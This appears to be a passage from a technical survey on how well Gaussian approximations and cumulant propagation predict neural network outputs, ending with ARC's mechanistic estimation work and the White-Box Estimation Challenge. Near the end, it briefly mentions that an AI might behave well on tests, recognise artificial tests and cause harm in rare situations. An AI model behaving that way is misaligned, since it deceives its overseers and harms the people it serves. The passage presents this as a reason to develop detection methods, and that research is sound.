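and E(s) = √2/2 ≈ 0.707. The mean output is 29% lower than the Gaussian replacement predicts. The small network with two hidden neurons would average 0.10 instead of 0.14.

The 29% is the same for any width, depth or weights, whether or not the network is trained, unless the mean on g is zero, in which case both means are zero. The mean squared output, however, matches the Gaussian prediction because E(s²) = 1.

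The overlaps are harmless in this example, so the lengths are entirely to blame. |x|²/d is close to 0 for half of the inputs and close to 2 for the rest, and it never settles near 1. For any input whose direction is independent of its length, the mean output changes by the factor

E|x| / √(E|x|²),

compared with an input of constant length. If the lengths have a standard deviation of 20% of their mean, this factor is 0.98, so moderate variation does little damage.

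Statisticians call such data elliptical when the Gaussian vector can have any covariance. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (2024) notes that the central limit theorem for one direction then holds only when we condition on the scale. This suggests making one Gaussian calculation for each value of the scale and averaging the results. For a bias-free ReLU network, it is enough to make one calculation and multiply the result by the factor above.

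An input's own coordinates can determine its scale. In a counterexample from *Uniform Convergence with Square-Root Lipschitz Loss* (2023), the size of most coordinates is a function of a few others. For example, let x₁ be a standard Gaussian and let every other coordinate be |x₁| times its own independent standard Gaussian. All the coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1, so the covariance matrix doesn't show how they depend on each other. But x₁ sets the length of the whole vector, and when d is large the mean output of a typical bias-free ReLU network is about 20% below the Gaussian prediction.

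### Heavy tails and sparse inputs

Heavy tails (unusually frequent large values) are a problem when they affect the length of the whole input. If the coordinates are independent and each has a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, scaled to variance 1, then |x|²/d approaches 1 by the law of large numbers, and the projections become Gaussian. Convergence is slow, and the cumulant law does not apply because the fourth moment is infinite.

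We can also produce the same distribution for each coordinate by multiplying one Gaussian vector by a single heavy-tailed scale. The covariance is again the identity, but the mean output of a bias-free ReLU network is 20% too low at every d. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that no linear projection can remove such a tail. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) compared classifiers on data with equal means and covariances and found that the same distinction matters for trained models.

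For sparse inputs, the accuracy of the Gaussian approximation depends on how much the input's length varies. A one-hot vector always has exactly one spike, so its length is fixed. Now let each coordinate independently be ±√d with total probability 1/d and zero otherwise, a signed version of an example from Dümbgen and Zerial. The covariance is still the identity and each input has one spike on average, but the number of spikes follows a Poisson distribution. About 37% of inputs are blank, and the mean output is 23% below the Gaussian prediction. This does not contradict the d^(1−k/2) law, because each coordinate's fourth cumulant grows with d. With an average of 100 spikes per input, the lengths are nearly constant and the error is only about 0.1%.

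### Non-zero means, dominant directions and clusters

If the inputs have a non-zero mean μ, we can split the projection into w·μ + w·(x − μ). For a given neuron, w·μ is a fixed number, and the Gaussian replacement includes it exactly. So the two conditions need to hold only for the centred input x − μ.

For example, let the pixels be independent with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3. Two different images then have a cosine similarity of about 0.74, far from orthogonal, because they share an average image. A neuron's pre-activation is still close to Gaussian across inputs, with standard deviation 0.3. Its mean is w·μ, which varies between neurons and is typically about 0.5 in size. Using zero as the mean for every neuron would be a serious mistake, even though w·μ averages to zero over the weights.

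If one direction carries a fixed share of the input variance, the data's distribution along that direction also makes up a fixed share of the random projection z. When that distribution is Gaussian, replacing the inputs with Gaussian ones still works, even if the effective dimension is close to 1. A low effective dimension is therefore a reason to check the leading directions, but it doesn't by itself mean that the replacement fails.

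Two well-separated clusters are a common case where those directions are not Gaussian. Suppose x is a or −a with equal probability, plus Gaussian noise, and the separation accounts for half the total variance. At a neuron where w·a has its typical size of 0.71, z is an equal mixture of two Gaussians with means ±0.71 and variance ½. The ReLU's mean output is 0.412, compared with 0.399 for a single Gaussian of the same total variance, so the error is only about 3%. The error would be larger for a statistic that depends on the density near zero or on the tails.

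The mean and covariance can be enough even when the inputs are clustered. The signed one-hot distribution consists of 2d clusters of zero width, and they are enough there because no small set of directions dominates. When a few clusters do dominate, the natural fix is to give each its own mean and covariance, pass them through the network separately and add up the results. Fischer and colleagues tested this on two-dimensional inputs with four clusters, using 50 random ReLU networks in each setting. The predicted output distributions were close to the simulated ones, and the error grew only mildly with depth. According to work reviewed by Wen and colleagues, a single Gaussian can also give the wrong test error for clustered data when the readout is trained.

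### Sparse and convolutional weights

The theorem assumes dense weights, so that each neuron reads every coordinate. A neuron that reads only r coordinates has an input of dimension r, and both conditions must hold for that smaller input. Suppose each neuron reads 9 of the 1,000 coordinates of the signed one-hot vector, with weights of variance 1/9. Its pre-activation is zero for 99.1% of inputs. Averaged over weights, the ReLU's mean output is about a tenth of the Gaussian prediction, even though the input's mean and covariance match those of the Gaussian.

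A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of an image. A 3-by-3 filter on a greyscale image covers 9 neighbouring pixels, which are usually strongly correlated. If every pair has correlation 0.9, the patch has an effective dimension of 1.2. The filter's output then mostly follows the brightness of the patch, and is Gaussian only if that brightness is Gaussian. Enlarging the image or adding filters does not bring the output closer to Gaussian, because each filter still covers 9 pixels. Filters in later convolutional layers sum more terms because they cover many channels, but those terms all depend on a small region of the image.

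For weights that are not a dense random draw, we need a test that uses the actual weights. In *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*, Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues (2020) proved a bound on the error of the Gaussian approximation that depends on the given weights. Their inputs come from passing a Gaussian vector through one layer with a non-linear activation function, so the coordinates are not Gaussian. The bound grows when the weights line up with directions in which the inputs are strongly correlated.

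### Typical outputs and rare ones

Distributions with the same mean and variance can have very different tails. If z has mean 0 and variance 1, the probability that it exceeds t > 0 can be anything from 0 to 1/(1 + t²). At t = 3 the upper limit is 10%, while a Gaussian gives 0.135%. At t = 5 the limit is 3.8%, and a Gaussian gives about 3 in 10 million.

The earlier examples show errors in both directions:

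| Input, for a neuron with variance 1 | Error in mean ReLU output if we assume a Gaussian | Probability that z > 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | none | 0.135% |
| Two clusters, w·a = 0.71 | 3% too low | 0.030% |
| Gaussian times 0 or √2 | 41% too high | 0.85% |

(The 41% is the same difference as the earlier 29%, but relative to the smaller value instead of the larger, since 1/0.707 = 1.41.) For the last input, the chance of exceeding 5 is about 350 times the Gaussian value.

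The Gaussian approximation can also give wrong tail probabilities when the Diaconis–Freedman conditions hold perfectly. For the signed one-hot input with d = 1,000, it gives a 0.003% probability that z exceeds 4. This is exactly the average of the true probability over weight draws, but it is wrong for every individual neuron. In about 94% of draws, none of the 2,000 possible values of z is above 4, so the true probability is zero. In the rest, it is at least 1 in 2,000, which is about 16 times the Gaussian value.

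A bound on the overall distance to a Gaussian is not enough in such cases, because an absolute error of 0.01 in probability is small for a typical event but 10,000 times the probability of a one-in-a-million event. Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by using Gaussian inputs, and they list input distributions known only through samples as an open challenge.

### What to measure on a dataset

El Karoui and Kösters (2011) warn in *Geometric sensitivity of random matrix results* that standard random-matrix models place strong hidden constraints on the geometry of data. They note that histograms of lengths and scalar products can show whether real data satisfy these constraints. The following measurements test a random network for the failures described above.

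1. Find the mean input and its share of the average squared length. Keep the mean in the Gaussian replacement, and subtract it from the data before the next three checks.
2. Plot the squared lengths divided by their average. Their standard deviation should be small, and a value near √(2/effective dimension) is what a Gaussian would give. For zero-mean data and a bias-free ReLU network, the ratio of the average length to the root-mean-square length estimates the error in the mean output.
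3. Take random pairs of different inputs and average their squared scalar product. Dividing by the square of the average squared length gives 1/(effective dimension). Pairs are safer than the sample covariance matrix, which can never show an effective dimension above the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs of nearly equal length and a true value of 3,000, the matrix would suggest about 750.
4. Compute the share of variance in each of the leading directions, and plot the data along any direction with a large share. Separate humps call for a separate Gaussian for each cluster.
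5. If neurons read only part of the input, repeat these checks on the parts they read, such as 3-by-3 patches.
6. Draw a few hundred weight vectors from the actual initialisation and project the data onto them. Compare the average ReLU output of each projection with the one-neuron formula. This catches problems that come from the weights, such as the ±1/√d weights in the one-hot example.
7. For a rare output, count how often it occurs on real inputs, if there are enough of them for it to show up. Passing the other six checks does not make a Gaussian estimate of a rare event reliable.

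## Tests on real images and what training changes

The conditions for replacing inputs with Gaussian ones apply to random weights. Training fits the weights to the data, so the replacement can work before training and fail afterwards. Fischer and colleagues tested this on real images by training networks from means and covariances alone and measuring the loss in accuracy.

### One Gaussian for each class

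Fischer and colleagues fitted a separate Gaussian to the images of each class, because a single Gaussian for the whole data set would carry no information about the labels. For MNIST this gives ten means and ten covariance matrices, and samples drawn from the resulting Gaussians are recognisable as digits. The inputs as a whole follow a mixture of ten Gaussians, which is not Gaussian.

The method relies on a property of the squared error. Suppose the network's outputs for class t have mean μₜ and covariance Σₜ, the target output is aₜ, and the class makes up a share pₜ of the data. The expected error is

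Σₜ pₜ (|μₜ − aₜ|² + tr Σₜ),

where the outer sum runs over classes. This holds for any output distribution. Covariance propagation gives approximate values of μₜ and Σₜ from the weights and the class's input statistics, so one can adjust the weights to reduce the error without running an image through the network. Fischer and colleagues then put the resulting weights into an ordinary network and tested it on real images.

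The MNIST networks had one to four hidden layers of 100 neurons and the activation function z + ½z². When trained on real digits, they classified at least about 94% of test images correctly. Training the same networks on samples from the class Gaussians lowered accuracy by 2.4 ± 0.7 percentage points. Also restricting the computation inside the network to means and covariances lowered accuracy by a further 0.9 ± 0.4 points.

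The original networks misclassified at most about 6% of the digits, so these losses in accuracy amount to at least 40% more mistakes with the Gaussian samples.

On CIFAR-10, networks with two hidden layers of 50 to 200 neurons reached 37.6% accuracy with the method based on means and covariances and 34.8% with ordinary training. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the class statistics were more accurate because they came from all 50,000 training images, while ordinary training estimates each step from 100 images. They also argue that an input with 3,072 coordinates suppresses the higher cumulants so strongly that fully connected networks mainly use Gaussian statistics.

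The experiment does not fully support that argument. An accuracy of 35% is low even for a fully connected network, since the 200-layer tanh networks of Hayou and colleagues reached 44%. The suppression also depends on many nearly independent coordinates, but neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. The result does show that means and covariances are enough to match what these small networks learned from real images.

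The activation function, z + ½z², also made the test easier. Unlike with ReLU, a neuron's mean output depends only on the mean and variance of its pre-activation, not on the higher cumulants.

The 0.9-point loss also doesn't measure how Gaussian the hidden layers are in a network trained on real digits. Both sides of that comparison used Gaussian inputs, and the weights on one side were chosen to work well under the approximation.

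A smaller experiment tested the approximation on networks trained in the usual way, using the two-dimensional task with four clusters, in which each class consists of two clusters at opposite corners of a square. The predicted output distributions were less accurate for trained ReLU networks than for random ones, but the errors remained modest. The trained networks reached 97.0% accuracy, close to the best possible 97.5%.

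In the same task, the number of Gaussians per class matters. With one Gaussian per class, both classes have mean zero and differ only in the sign of a covariance, whereas with one for each of the four clusters, the means differ and the covariances are the same. Training worked with either description, but when it switched from one Gaussian per class to one per cluster, the weights changed about as fast as they had at the start. Networks that started from the four-cluster solution hardly changed when training continued on actual samples.

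### A label that means and covariances cannot reveal

Fischer and colleagues also constructed a task in which both classes have the same mean and covariance. In the first class, the first coordinate is near −0.5 three quarters of the time and near 1.5 otherwise. The second class is its mirror image. This coordinate has mean 0 and variance 0.8 in both classes, but its third cumulant is 0.75 in the first and −0.75 in the second. The second coordinate contains only noise.

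Networks with four hidden layers reached at least 96% accuracy when trained on samples. Training from only the means and covariances gave 50%, because the two classes have the same means and covariances. Including the higher-order input cumulants in only the first layer's calculation recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy.

We can follow the information through two layers. Take a first-layer neuron that receives the first coordinate with weight 1 and no bias. Its output z + ½z² averages 0.4 for both classes, but the variance of the output is

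Var(z) + κ₃(z) + ¼Var(z²),

which is 1.78 for one class and 0.28 for the other. The Gaussian formula would give 1.12 for both. A neuron in the second layer turns half of this difference in variance into a difference in mean output, and from there ordinary covariance propagation is enough.

Fischer and colleagues conclude that higher-order statistics matter mainly in the first layer, which converts them into means and covariances for later layers. This fits the MNIST results, where making the input Gaussian reduced performance more than making the approximation inside the network. The constructed task shows that the conversion can happen, but with two input coordinates and a quadratic activation function, it is much simpler than image classification and doesn't show how common the conversion is.

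### Conditions for trained weights

The usual argument for Gaussian pre-activations needs independent weights, which training does not preserve. Fischer and colleagues derived other conditions under which a wide layer can pass on nearly Gaussian signals:

- Each weight is of order 1/√n, as at initialisation.
- The correlation between any two neurons in a layer is at most of order 1/n.
- Any two neurons in the next layer respond to nearly separate parts of the variation in this layer. If their weight vectors are w and w′ and the layer's output covariance is C, then wᵀCw′ must be small.

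All cumulants above the second are then at most of order 1/√n. The conditions still allow the weights to move far from their initial values, so the network can learn features. The conditions do not hold when many neurons duplicate the same signal, because the distribution of a sum of copies has the same shape as that of one copy.

Fischer and colleagues check the second condition for random networks by averaging over weights, which makes the covariance between two different neurons zero. In a single draw of the weights, a typical covariance is about 1/√n, so even an ordinary random network does not meet the condition. Covariance propagation still works well for such networks. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a trained network that violates them may still have Gaussian signals.

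### Training looks for the exceptional directions

By the Diaconis–Freedman theorem, most random projections of suitable data are nearly Gaussian. Projections onto a few directions can still be far from Gaussian, and training can find those directions.

Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian in every direction except one, v. Along v they also have mean 0 and variance 1, but their fourth cumulant is κ₄, so v cannot be identified from the data's mean and covariance. If a neuron's weight vector has length 1 and the cosine of its angle to v is α, its pre-activation has fourth cumulant α⁴κ₄. In 1,000 dimensions, a random weight vector typically has α ≈ 0.03, which makes the cumulant about a millionth of κ₄. At α = 0.5 it is a sixteenth of κ₄, and at α = 1 it equals κ₄.

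Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, measured this alignment in three convolutional networks as they trained on labelled photographs from ImageNet. They projected image patches onto the first-layer filters and computed the excess kurtosis of the projections, which is the fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance and is zero for a Gaussian. It was close to zero early in training, rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, and levelled off. During the rise, the filters became detectors of edges at particular positions and angles. Independent component analysis, which searches for the most non-Gaussian projections of its data, finds similar filters.

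The first layer's pre-activations became less Gaussian as the layer learned something useful, which is direct evidence against assuming that they stay Gaussian in a trained image network.

*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (Bardone, Merger and Goldt, 2026) explains why such directions take time to find. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, and the paper analyses a simple noise-removing network with one weight vector. At each training step, α changes roughly in proportion to α^(k−1), where k is the lowest order of statistic that distinguishes the direction and that the network can detect. k is 2 for a direction with unusually large variance and 4 for the direction v above. When α is 0.03, the push towards v is therefore about 1,000 times weaker than towards a high-variance direction, ignoring constant factors.

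Learning a direction from its variance therefore takes a number of samples roughly proportional to the input dimension d, while learning one from its fourth cumulant takes at least about d³ samples. But if the hidden variables behind the two directions are correlated, finding the high-variance direction helps the network find the other, and about d samples are enough for both. The delay in a real network thus depends on how the statistics of different orders are related.

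### Lower orders first

Experiments had already shown that networks tend to learn statistics in this order. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) trained identical copies of ResNet18, a convolutional network with skip connections, on CIFAR-10 and on three artificial versions of it. They tested all the copies on real CIFAR-10 images. One artificial version drew the images in each class from a Gaussian, and the other two came from image generators of increasing quality.

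| Training data | How long test accuracy matched training on real images |
|---|---|
| One Gaussian per class | about 50 steps |
| Generative adversarial networks, one per class | about 1,000 steps |
| Diffusion model | about 2,000 steps |

Fifty steps of 128 images each cover 6,400 images, about an eighth of the training set. The Gaussian description of what the network has learned therefore stops holding early in the first pass through the data. Two networks can also be equally accurate but make different predictions, and Refinetti and colleagues call for finer measures.

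They worked out the details for a single neuron that separates two classes. Its weight vector first points along the difference between the class means, then adjusts for the covariance within each class, and only later for the fourth cumulants. The neuron's decision boundary stays linear throughout, so training changes the information that determines its position but not the complexity of the function.

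Refinetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet to check whether the order is a side effect of random initial weights, which make signals nearly Gaussian. The trained network's weights were large and strongly correlated, but it showed the same order. So did a vision transformer, which applies attention to patches of an image.

Their results for a two-layer fully connected network bear on the CIFAR-10 test above. In the long run, this network did better on real images after training on the Gaussians than after training on the adversarial networks' more realistic images, so accurate means and covariances evidently matter a great deal for such a network. However, it too went on to use higher-order statistics when trained on real images, so the high input dimension does not confine fully connected networks to Gaussian statistics.

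Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the design in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, training on real images and testing on artificial ones. This shows more directly what happens when Gaussian inputs replace real ones in a trained network. Early in training, modern image classifiers recognised many samples from the class Gaussians. Later, their accuracy on these samples fell, often below the 10% expected from guessing, while they continued to improve on real images.

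They also edited real images so that the mean and covariance of one class matched those of another. After about 1,000 training steps, one type of network assigned more than 40% of the edited CIFAR-10 images to the class whose statistics they now matched. By the end of training, this effect had mostly disappeared.

Accuracy fell much less on MNIST, probably because Gaussian samples of digits still look like digits, while Gaussian samples of CIFAR-10 look nothing like aeroplanes or cats. The small Gaussian penalty that Fischer and colleagues found on MNIST is therefore weak evidence about other datasets.

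More recent work has found the same order in other settings. Bardone and colleagues trained a diffusion model on greyscale CIFAR-10 images and compared its error on real images with its error on samples from a single Gaussian fitted to the whole data set, which is a sensible comparison because the task has no class labels. The errors were equal for about 1,000 steps, then the error on real images became lower. Üre, Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data*, controlled the skewness and kurtosis of artificial data and found that two-layer networks began to use them only after the mean and covariance.

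### Language models

For text, which consists of discrete tokens, the equivalents of means and covariances are token frequencies. If each token in a sequence becomes a one-hot vector, the average of these vectors gives the frequencies of single tokens, and the average products of two coordinates give the frequencies of pairs. Belrose and colleagues proved the general version, which relates moments of order k to the frequencies of groups of k tokens.

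The Pythia language models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters, were tested on artificial text that matched real text only in the frequencies of single tokens or of adjacent pairs. They predicted this text best after 64 to 256 training steps and then got worse until about step 1,000, like the image classifiers. After that they improved again, probably because they had learned to infer a passage's statistics while processing it, since their predictions now improved from the beginning of a passage to the end.

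In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) looked beyond pairwise interactions. They built artificial versions of a collection of Wikipedia articles that kept only interactions among limited numbers of tokens. A small BERT-style transformer had similar errors on all versions for about 20 passes through the data. After about 60 passes, its error stopped falling on the versions with only low-order interactions but continued to fall on the version with higher-order ones.

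The order of learning is well supported, but its cause is less certain. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more study of training dynamics, suggests that networks may simply learn frequent patterns first, and that these happen to be easy to describe with low-order statistics. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) trained transformers on a mixture of sequences in which the next token depended on either the last token or the last three. The models took longer to learn the three-token dependence when those sequences were rarer, so frequency matters. But they reliably learned the one-token dependence even when those sequences made up a small fraction of the mixture, which frequency alone does not explain.

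### Signals inside trained transformers

Whether a trained transformer's signals are Gaussian depends on which average is used. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considered the average over inputs, examining random projections of the signals in a range of trained models. In most layers the excess kurtosis was below about 0.3, so these projections were close to Gaussian. In one late layer of ESM3, a protein sequence model, it was 1.11, and the largest value along a typical random direction was 8.0 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 4.3 expected for a Gaussian.

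These measurements agree with the projection theorem, but the weights applied to the signals in a trained model are not random. A neuron in the next layer may have learned one of the exceptional directions, as the edge detectors did.

The mean-field recursion describes a different distribution, that of the pre-activations across all the neurons in a layer for one fixed input. In a wide random network, this distribution is Gaussian. In trained transformers, the corresponding distribution of a token's activations can be extremely uneven. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), every model examined so far has a few coordinates hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical. They occur mainly at a single token position and hardly change between inputs.

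Engineers who store these signals with fewer bits often measure such outliers by kurtosis too, which can cause confusion. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) uses the kurtosis across the coordinates of one vector. If 999 coordinates of a vector are standard Gaussian and the last is always 100, this kurtosis is about 800, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. But the last coordinate does not vary from input to input, so a Gaussian replacement with the right mean would reproduce it exactly. The mean-field theory could not, because it treats all neurons in a layer alike.

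The outliers also depend on the training method. *S2D* (2026) cites evidence that excess kurtosis grows beyond 100 in models trained with Adam, which sets a separate step size for each weight, but stays much lower with plain gradient descent.

Skip connections help non-Gaussian signals survive. A dense matrix with weights of similar size mixes many coordinates, so each output is closer to Gaussian than the inputs were. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) proves this for orthogonal matrices and shows that a skip connection counteracts this effect by adding the unmixed coordinate back to the result. An outlier can then pass from layer to layer however wide the model is.

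## Corrections beyond covariance and their limits in deep networks

Covariance propagation ignores every cumulant above the second, so extra computation cannot make its estimate for a given network more accurate. Cumulant propagation also tracks higher cumulants, up to a chosen order K. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) introduced the idea in 2022, and Wu and colleagues, also at ARC, adapted it to wide random networks with Gaussian inputs. The method far outperforms sampling in wide, shallow networks, but its error grows quickly with depth.

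### How non-Gaussian signals arise

The cumulants in this section are over random inputs, for one fixed draw of the weights. The distribution first departs from a Gaussian at the first activation function. If a neuron's pre-activation has mean 0 and variance 1, ReLU gives its output a third cumulant of about 0.33.

ReLU also creates third cumulants between different neurons. Suppose three pre-activations are jointly Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and pairwise correlations of 1/16, a typical size at width 256. Their joint third cumulant is zero, but the joint third cumulant of their ReLU outputs is about 0.0012.

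The third cumulant of a second-layer pre-activation is a sum over n³ third cumulants of first-layer neurons, each multiplied by three weights of random sign. The n cumulants of single neurons are much larger than those of three different neurons, but there are far fewer of them. Each group contributes an amount of order 1/n to the sum, so tracking only the skewness of individual neurons would miss a large part of the effect.

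The third cumulant κ₃ and the fourth, κ₄, then change the neuron's mean output. For a ReLU neuron whose pre-activation has mean μ and variance 1,

E(y) ≈ μΦ(μ) + p(μ) − κ₃ μ p(μ)/6 + κ₄ (μ² − 1) p(μ)/24.

The first two terms are the Gaussian formula. With μ = 1 and κ₃ = 0.1, the third term lowers the mean output from 1.083 to 1.079. This small change occurs in every layer after the first.

### Passing cumulants through a layer

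The linear step is exact for any distribution. For third cumulants it is

κ(zᵢ, zⱼ, zₖ) = Σ Wᵢₐ Wⱼ_b Wₖ_c κ(yₐ, y_b, y_c),

where the sum runs over all a, b and c. Applying the three weight matrices one at a time takes about n⁴ operations.

For the activation function, Wu and colleagues use a formula that extends the series for the covariance of two neurons. Let hₖ(i) again be the kth derivative of neuron i's Gaussian mean output with respect to the mean of its pre-activation, and let C₁₂ be the covariance of z₁ and z₂. To lowest order, the third cumulant of three different neurons is

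κ(y₁, y₂, y₃) ≈ h₁(1) h₁(2) h₁(3) κ(z₁, z₂, z₃) + h₂(1) h₁(2) h₁(3) C₁₂ C₁₃ + two similar terms.

The first term passes on non-Gaussianity from earlier layers. The other terms create new non-Gaussianity from covariances, and they produced the 0.0012 in the example.

Each term of the full formula corresponds to a diagram in which covariances link pairs of neurons and higher cumulants link larger groups. Only diagrams that connect all the neurons count, because a cumulant excludes the contributions of separate groups. Higher cumulants also contribute to lower ones. For example, κ(z₁, z₁, z₂) adds ½h₂(1)h₁(2)κ(z₁, z₁, z₂) to the covariance of y₁ and y₂.

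### Cumulants that repeat a neuron

Like the covariance series, this formula is accurate only for weakly correlated neurons, so it fails for cumulants that repeat a neuron, such as κ(y₁, y₁, y₂). For a single ReLU neuron, where all three correlations are 1, it gives a third cumulant of 0.299 at any width, while the true value is 0.326.

Wu and colleagues extend the exact treatment of variances to higher orders with power cumulants, which treat y₁² as a new function of z₁ with its own Hermite expansion. They first compute the covariance of y₁² and y₂, where no neuron appears twice, and then use the identity

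κ(y₁, y₁, y₂) = κ(y₁², y₂) − 2 κ(y₁) κ(y₁, y₂).

Odd values of K need another adjustment. Most fourth cumulants are smaller than the third cumulants, but those of the form κ(zᵢ, zᵢ, zⱼ, zⱼ) are typically of order 1/n, like the third cumulants. When K = 3, the algorithm therefore also tracks their sum over all pairs of neurons. Mean propagation (K = 1) tracks the average variance for the same reason.

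Without these adjustments, the higher-order versions fail in the same way as covariance propagation with truncated variances. In Wu and colleagues' tests with four hidden layers, the error stopped falling as the width grew.

### Error, cost and depth

Wu and colleagues proved their results for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, no biases, independent Gaussian weights of variance 2/n and standard Gaussian inputs. Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error of order 1/n^K. The method estimates an average over inputs for one network, but the error bound is an average over weights, so it does not guarantee a good estimate for every network.

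The basic algorithm takes about n^(K+1) operations. For K ≥ 3, a factorised version stores the largest set of cumulants as products of smaller arrays, which reduces the cost to about n^K without changing the answer. The leading terms for ReLU networks are:

| K | Mean squared error | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | order 1/n | 4n²L |
| 2 | order 1/n² | 7n³L |
| 3, factorised | order 1/n³ | 30n³L² |
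| 4, factorised | order 1/n⁴ | 24n⁴L² |

Running one input through the network takes about 2n²L operations. To reach an error of order 1/n³, sampling needs about n³ inputs and so n⁵ operations, compared with n³ for the factorised algorithm. The theorem guarantees a speedup of only a factor of n because it covers every error tolerance of order 1/n² or less (as long as the tolerance shrinks no faster than some power of n). K must be a whole number, so a tolerance just below 1/n³ requires the full number of operations for K = 4.

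The proofs treat depth as a constant. From a rough analysis of how errors accumulate, Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error, divided by the output's variance over inputs, is at most

c_K (L/n)^K,

where c_K depends only on K. In their tests at width 256, the error grew roughly as L^K in the deeper networks.

Error therefore falls fastest with width and grows fastest with depth at higher orders. Going from 2 to 8 hidden layers should multiply the error at K = 4 by 4⁴ = 256. The factorised algorithm also needs 16 times as much compute, while drawing a sample needs only 4 times as much. Together, these changes should reduce the algorithm's advantage over sampling by a factor of about 1,000.

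### Experiments at width 256

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithms on random ReLU networks with up to 12 hidden layers, using about 17 billion sampled inputs to find the true mean outputs. They compared each algorithm with sampling that used the same number of operations.

With 2 hidden layers and width 256, the factorised versions had about 1,000 times less error than sampling. With 4 layers, the factor was between 10 and 100. With 8 layers, the algorithms did worse than sampling once K reached 4. The decline in the advantage over sampling from 2 to 8 layers is close to the thousandfold loss that the conjecture implies.

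Quasi-random inputs, which cover the space more evenly than independent draws, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. GELU and tanh networks gave results similar to those of ReLU networks. In narrow networks, raising K could make the estimate worse.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the algorithms still beat sampling at 2 layers but generally did less well than they did by operation count, partly because the researchers had not optimised their code.

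### Estimating rare outputs

Higher cumulants matter more for rare events than for averages. If a pre-activation has mean 0, variance 1 and third cumulant κ₃, the first correction to the probability that it exceeds t is

κ₃ (t² − 1) p(t)/6.

At t = 3, a third cumulant of 0.1 raises the estimated probability from 0.135% to 0.194%. At t = 5, the same cumulant triples the estimate, and a cumulant of −0.1 would make it negative. Correcting for a few cumulants can therefore greatly improve estimates of moderately rare events, but the correction fails far enough into the tail.

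Wu and colleagues tested this in networks with four hidden layers of width 256. The last activation function output 1 if its input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so the mean output was the probability that the input exceeded 3. They compared third-order propagation with an estimate from 5,695 samples, which took about as much computation.

Sampling stops being useful at a probability of 1/5,695, but third-order propagation had a relative error below 30% at probabilities 100 times smaller, around 2 in a million. It remained better than the alternatives down to about 2 in 100 million, where no method did much better than guessing zero.

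One alternative used the samples to fit a Gaussian to each final pre-activation and computed the tail probability from the fit. Another also estimated the third cumulant from the samples, which helped, but calculating the cumulants from the weights worked better. Most of the Gaussian method's error came from ignoring the higher cumulants.

The estimates can also guide training because they are differentiable with respect to the weights. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, using covariance propagation to estimate the difference between their outputs. This worked slightly worse than ordinary training on samples, possibly because sampling errors vary from step to step and partly average out, while the error of covariance propagation is systematic.

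ARC's interest in the problem comes from AI safety. A capable AI system might behave well on every input its developers try but cause harm in a rare situation, and it might recognise artificial tests. An estimate calculated from the weights could reveal such behaviour without anyone finding an input that triggers it, and training could then make it less likely. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the present methods rely on random initial weights. Training can make particular higher cumulants much more important, and the algorithm would need a way to identify which ones to track.

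### A public test of depth

In 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd held the White-Box Estimation Challenge to find better algorithms. ARC wrote in the announcement that its own methods "break down as the depth grows" and that it strongly expected the best solutions to use no sampling.

Entrants wrote programs that took the weights of a random ReLU network and estimated each final neuron's mean output over standard Gaussian inputs. AIcrowd allowed any method, including sampling, within a fixed budget of operations. The score was the mean squared error multiplied by the fraction of the budget used. This fraction had a minimum value so that inaccurate methods could not win by using very little compute.

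The warm-up round used networks with 8 layers of 256 neurons. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced an increase to 32 layers at the same width, which raised L/n to 1/8.

The findings below come from entrants' own write-ups and a participant's survey of them. The scores are from public leaderboards and are not official final results, since AIcrowd planned to decide the prizes by rerunning the programs on new networks.

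### A small bias that builds up

In the 32-layer networks, covariance propagation overestimated the final means by about 0.8%. *A technique census of Phase 1*, the participant's survey, credits this finding to the entrant pscamillo, who multiplied the estimated means by 0.9921 and reduced the mean squared error about threefold. At this depth, the single constant did as well as full third-order propagation with one five-hundredth of the computation.

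A bias of 0.8% matters because the contest required high accuracy. The final outputs have a mean square of about 1 on average, so the bias alone contributes about 6 × 10⁻⁵ to the mean squared error. Plain sampling with the full budget had an error of about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷, roughly 100 times smaller.

Another entrant, hyojun_kwon, traced the bias to errors that build up over the layers. Kaiming initialisation preserves small errors in the estimated means much as it preserves the signal, so an error made in the third layer reaches the last layer at about its original size, along with the errors from all the other layers. Nobody has yet derived the value 0.992 from the equations.

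Correcting the error inside the calculation was harder than correcting it at the end. Errors from different layers partly cancel, so removing one can increase the final error. The entrant trim_qewas replaced the calculated variances with the true ones and found that the final error became 8.5 times larger.

In hyojun_kwon's tests, the gain from third-order propagation also shrank with depth, from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32 layers, where the method was also unstable. Its error grew by factors of 3.1, 7.9 and 11.8 over three successive doublings of depth. Under an L³ law, it would grow by a factor of 8 each time.

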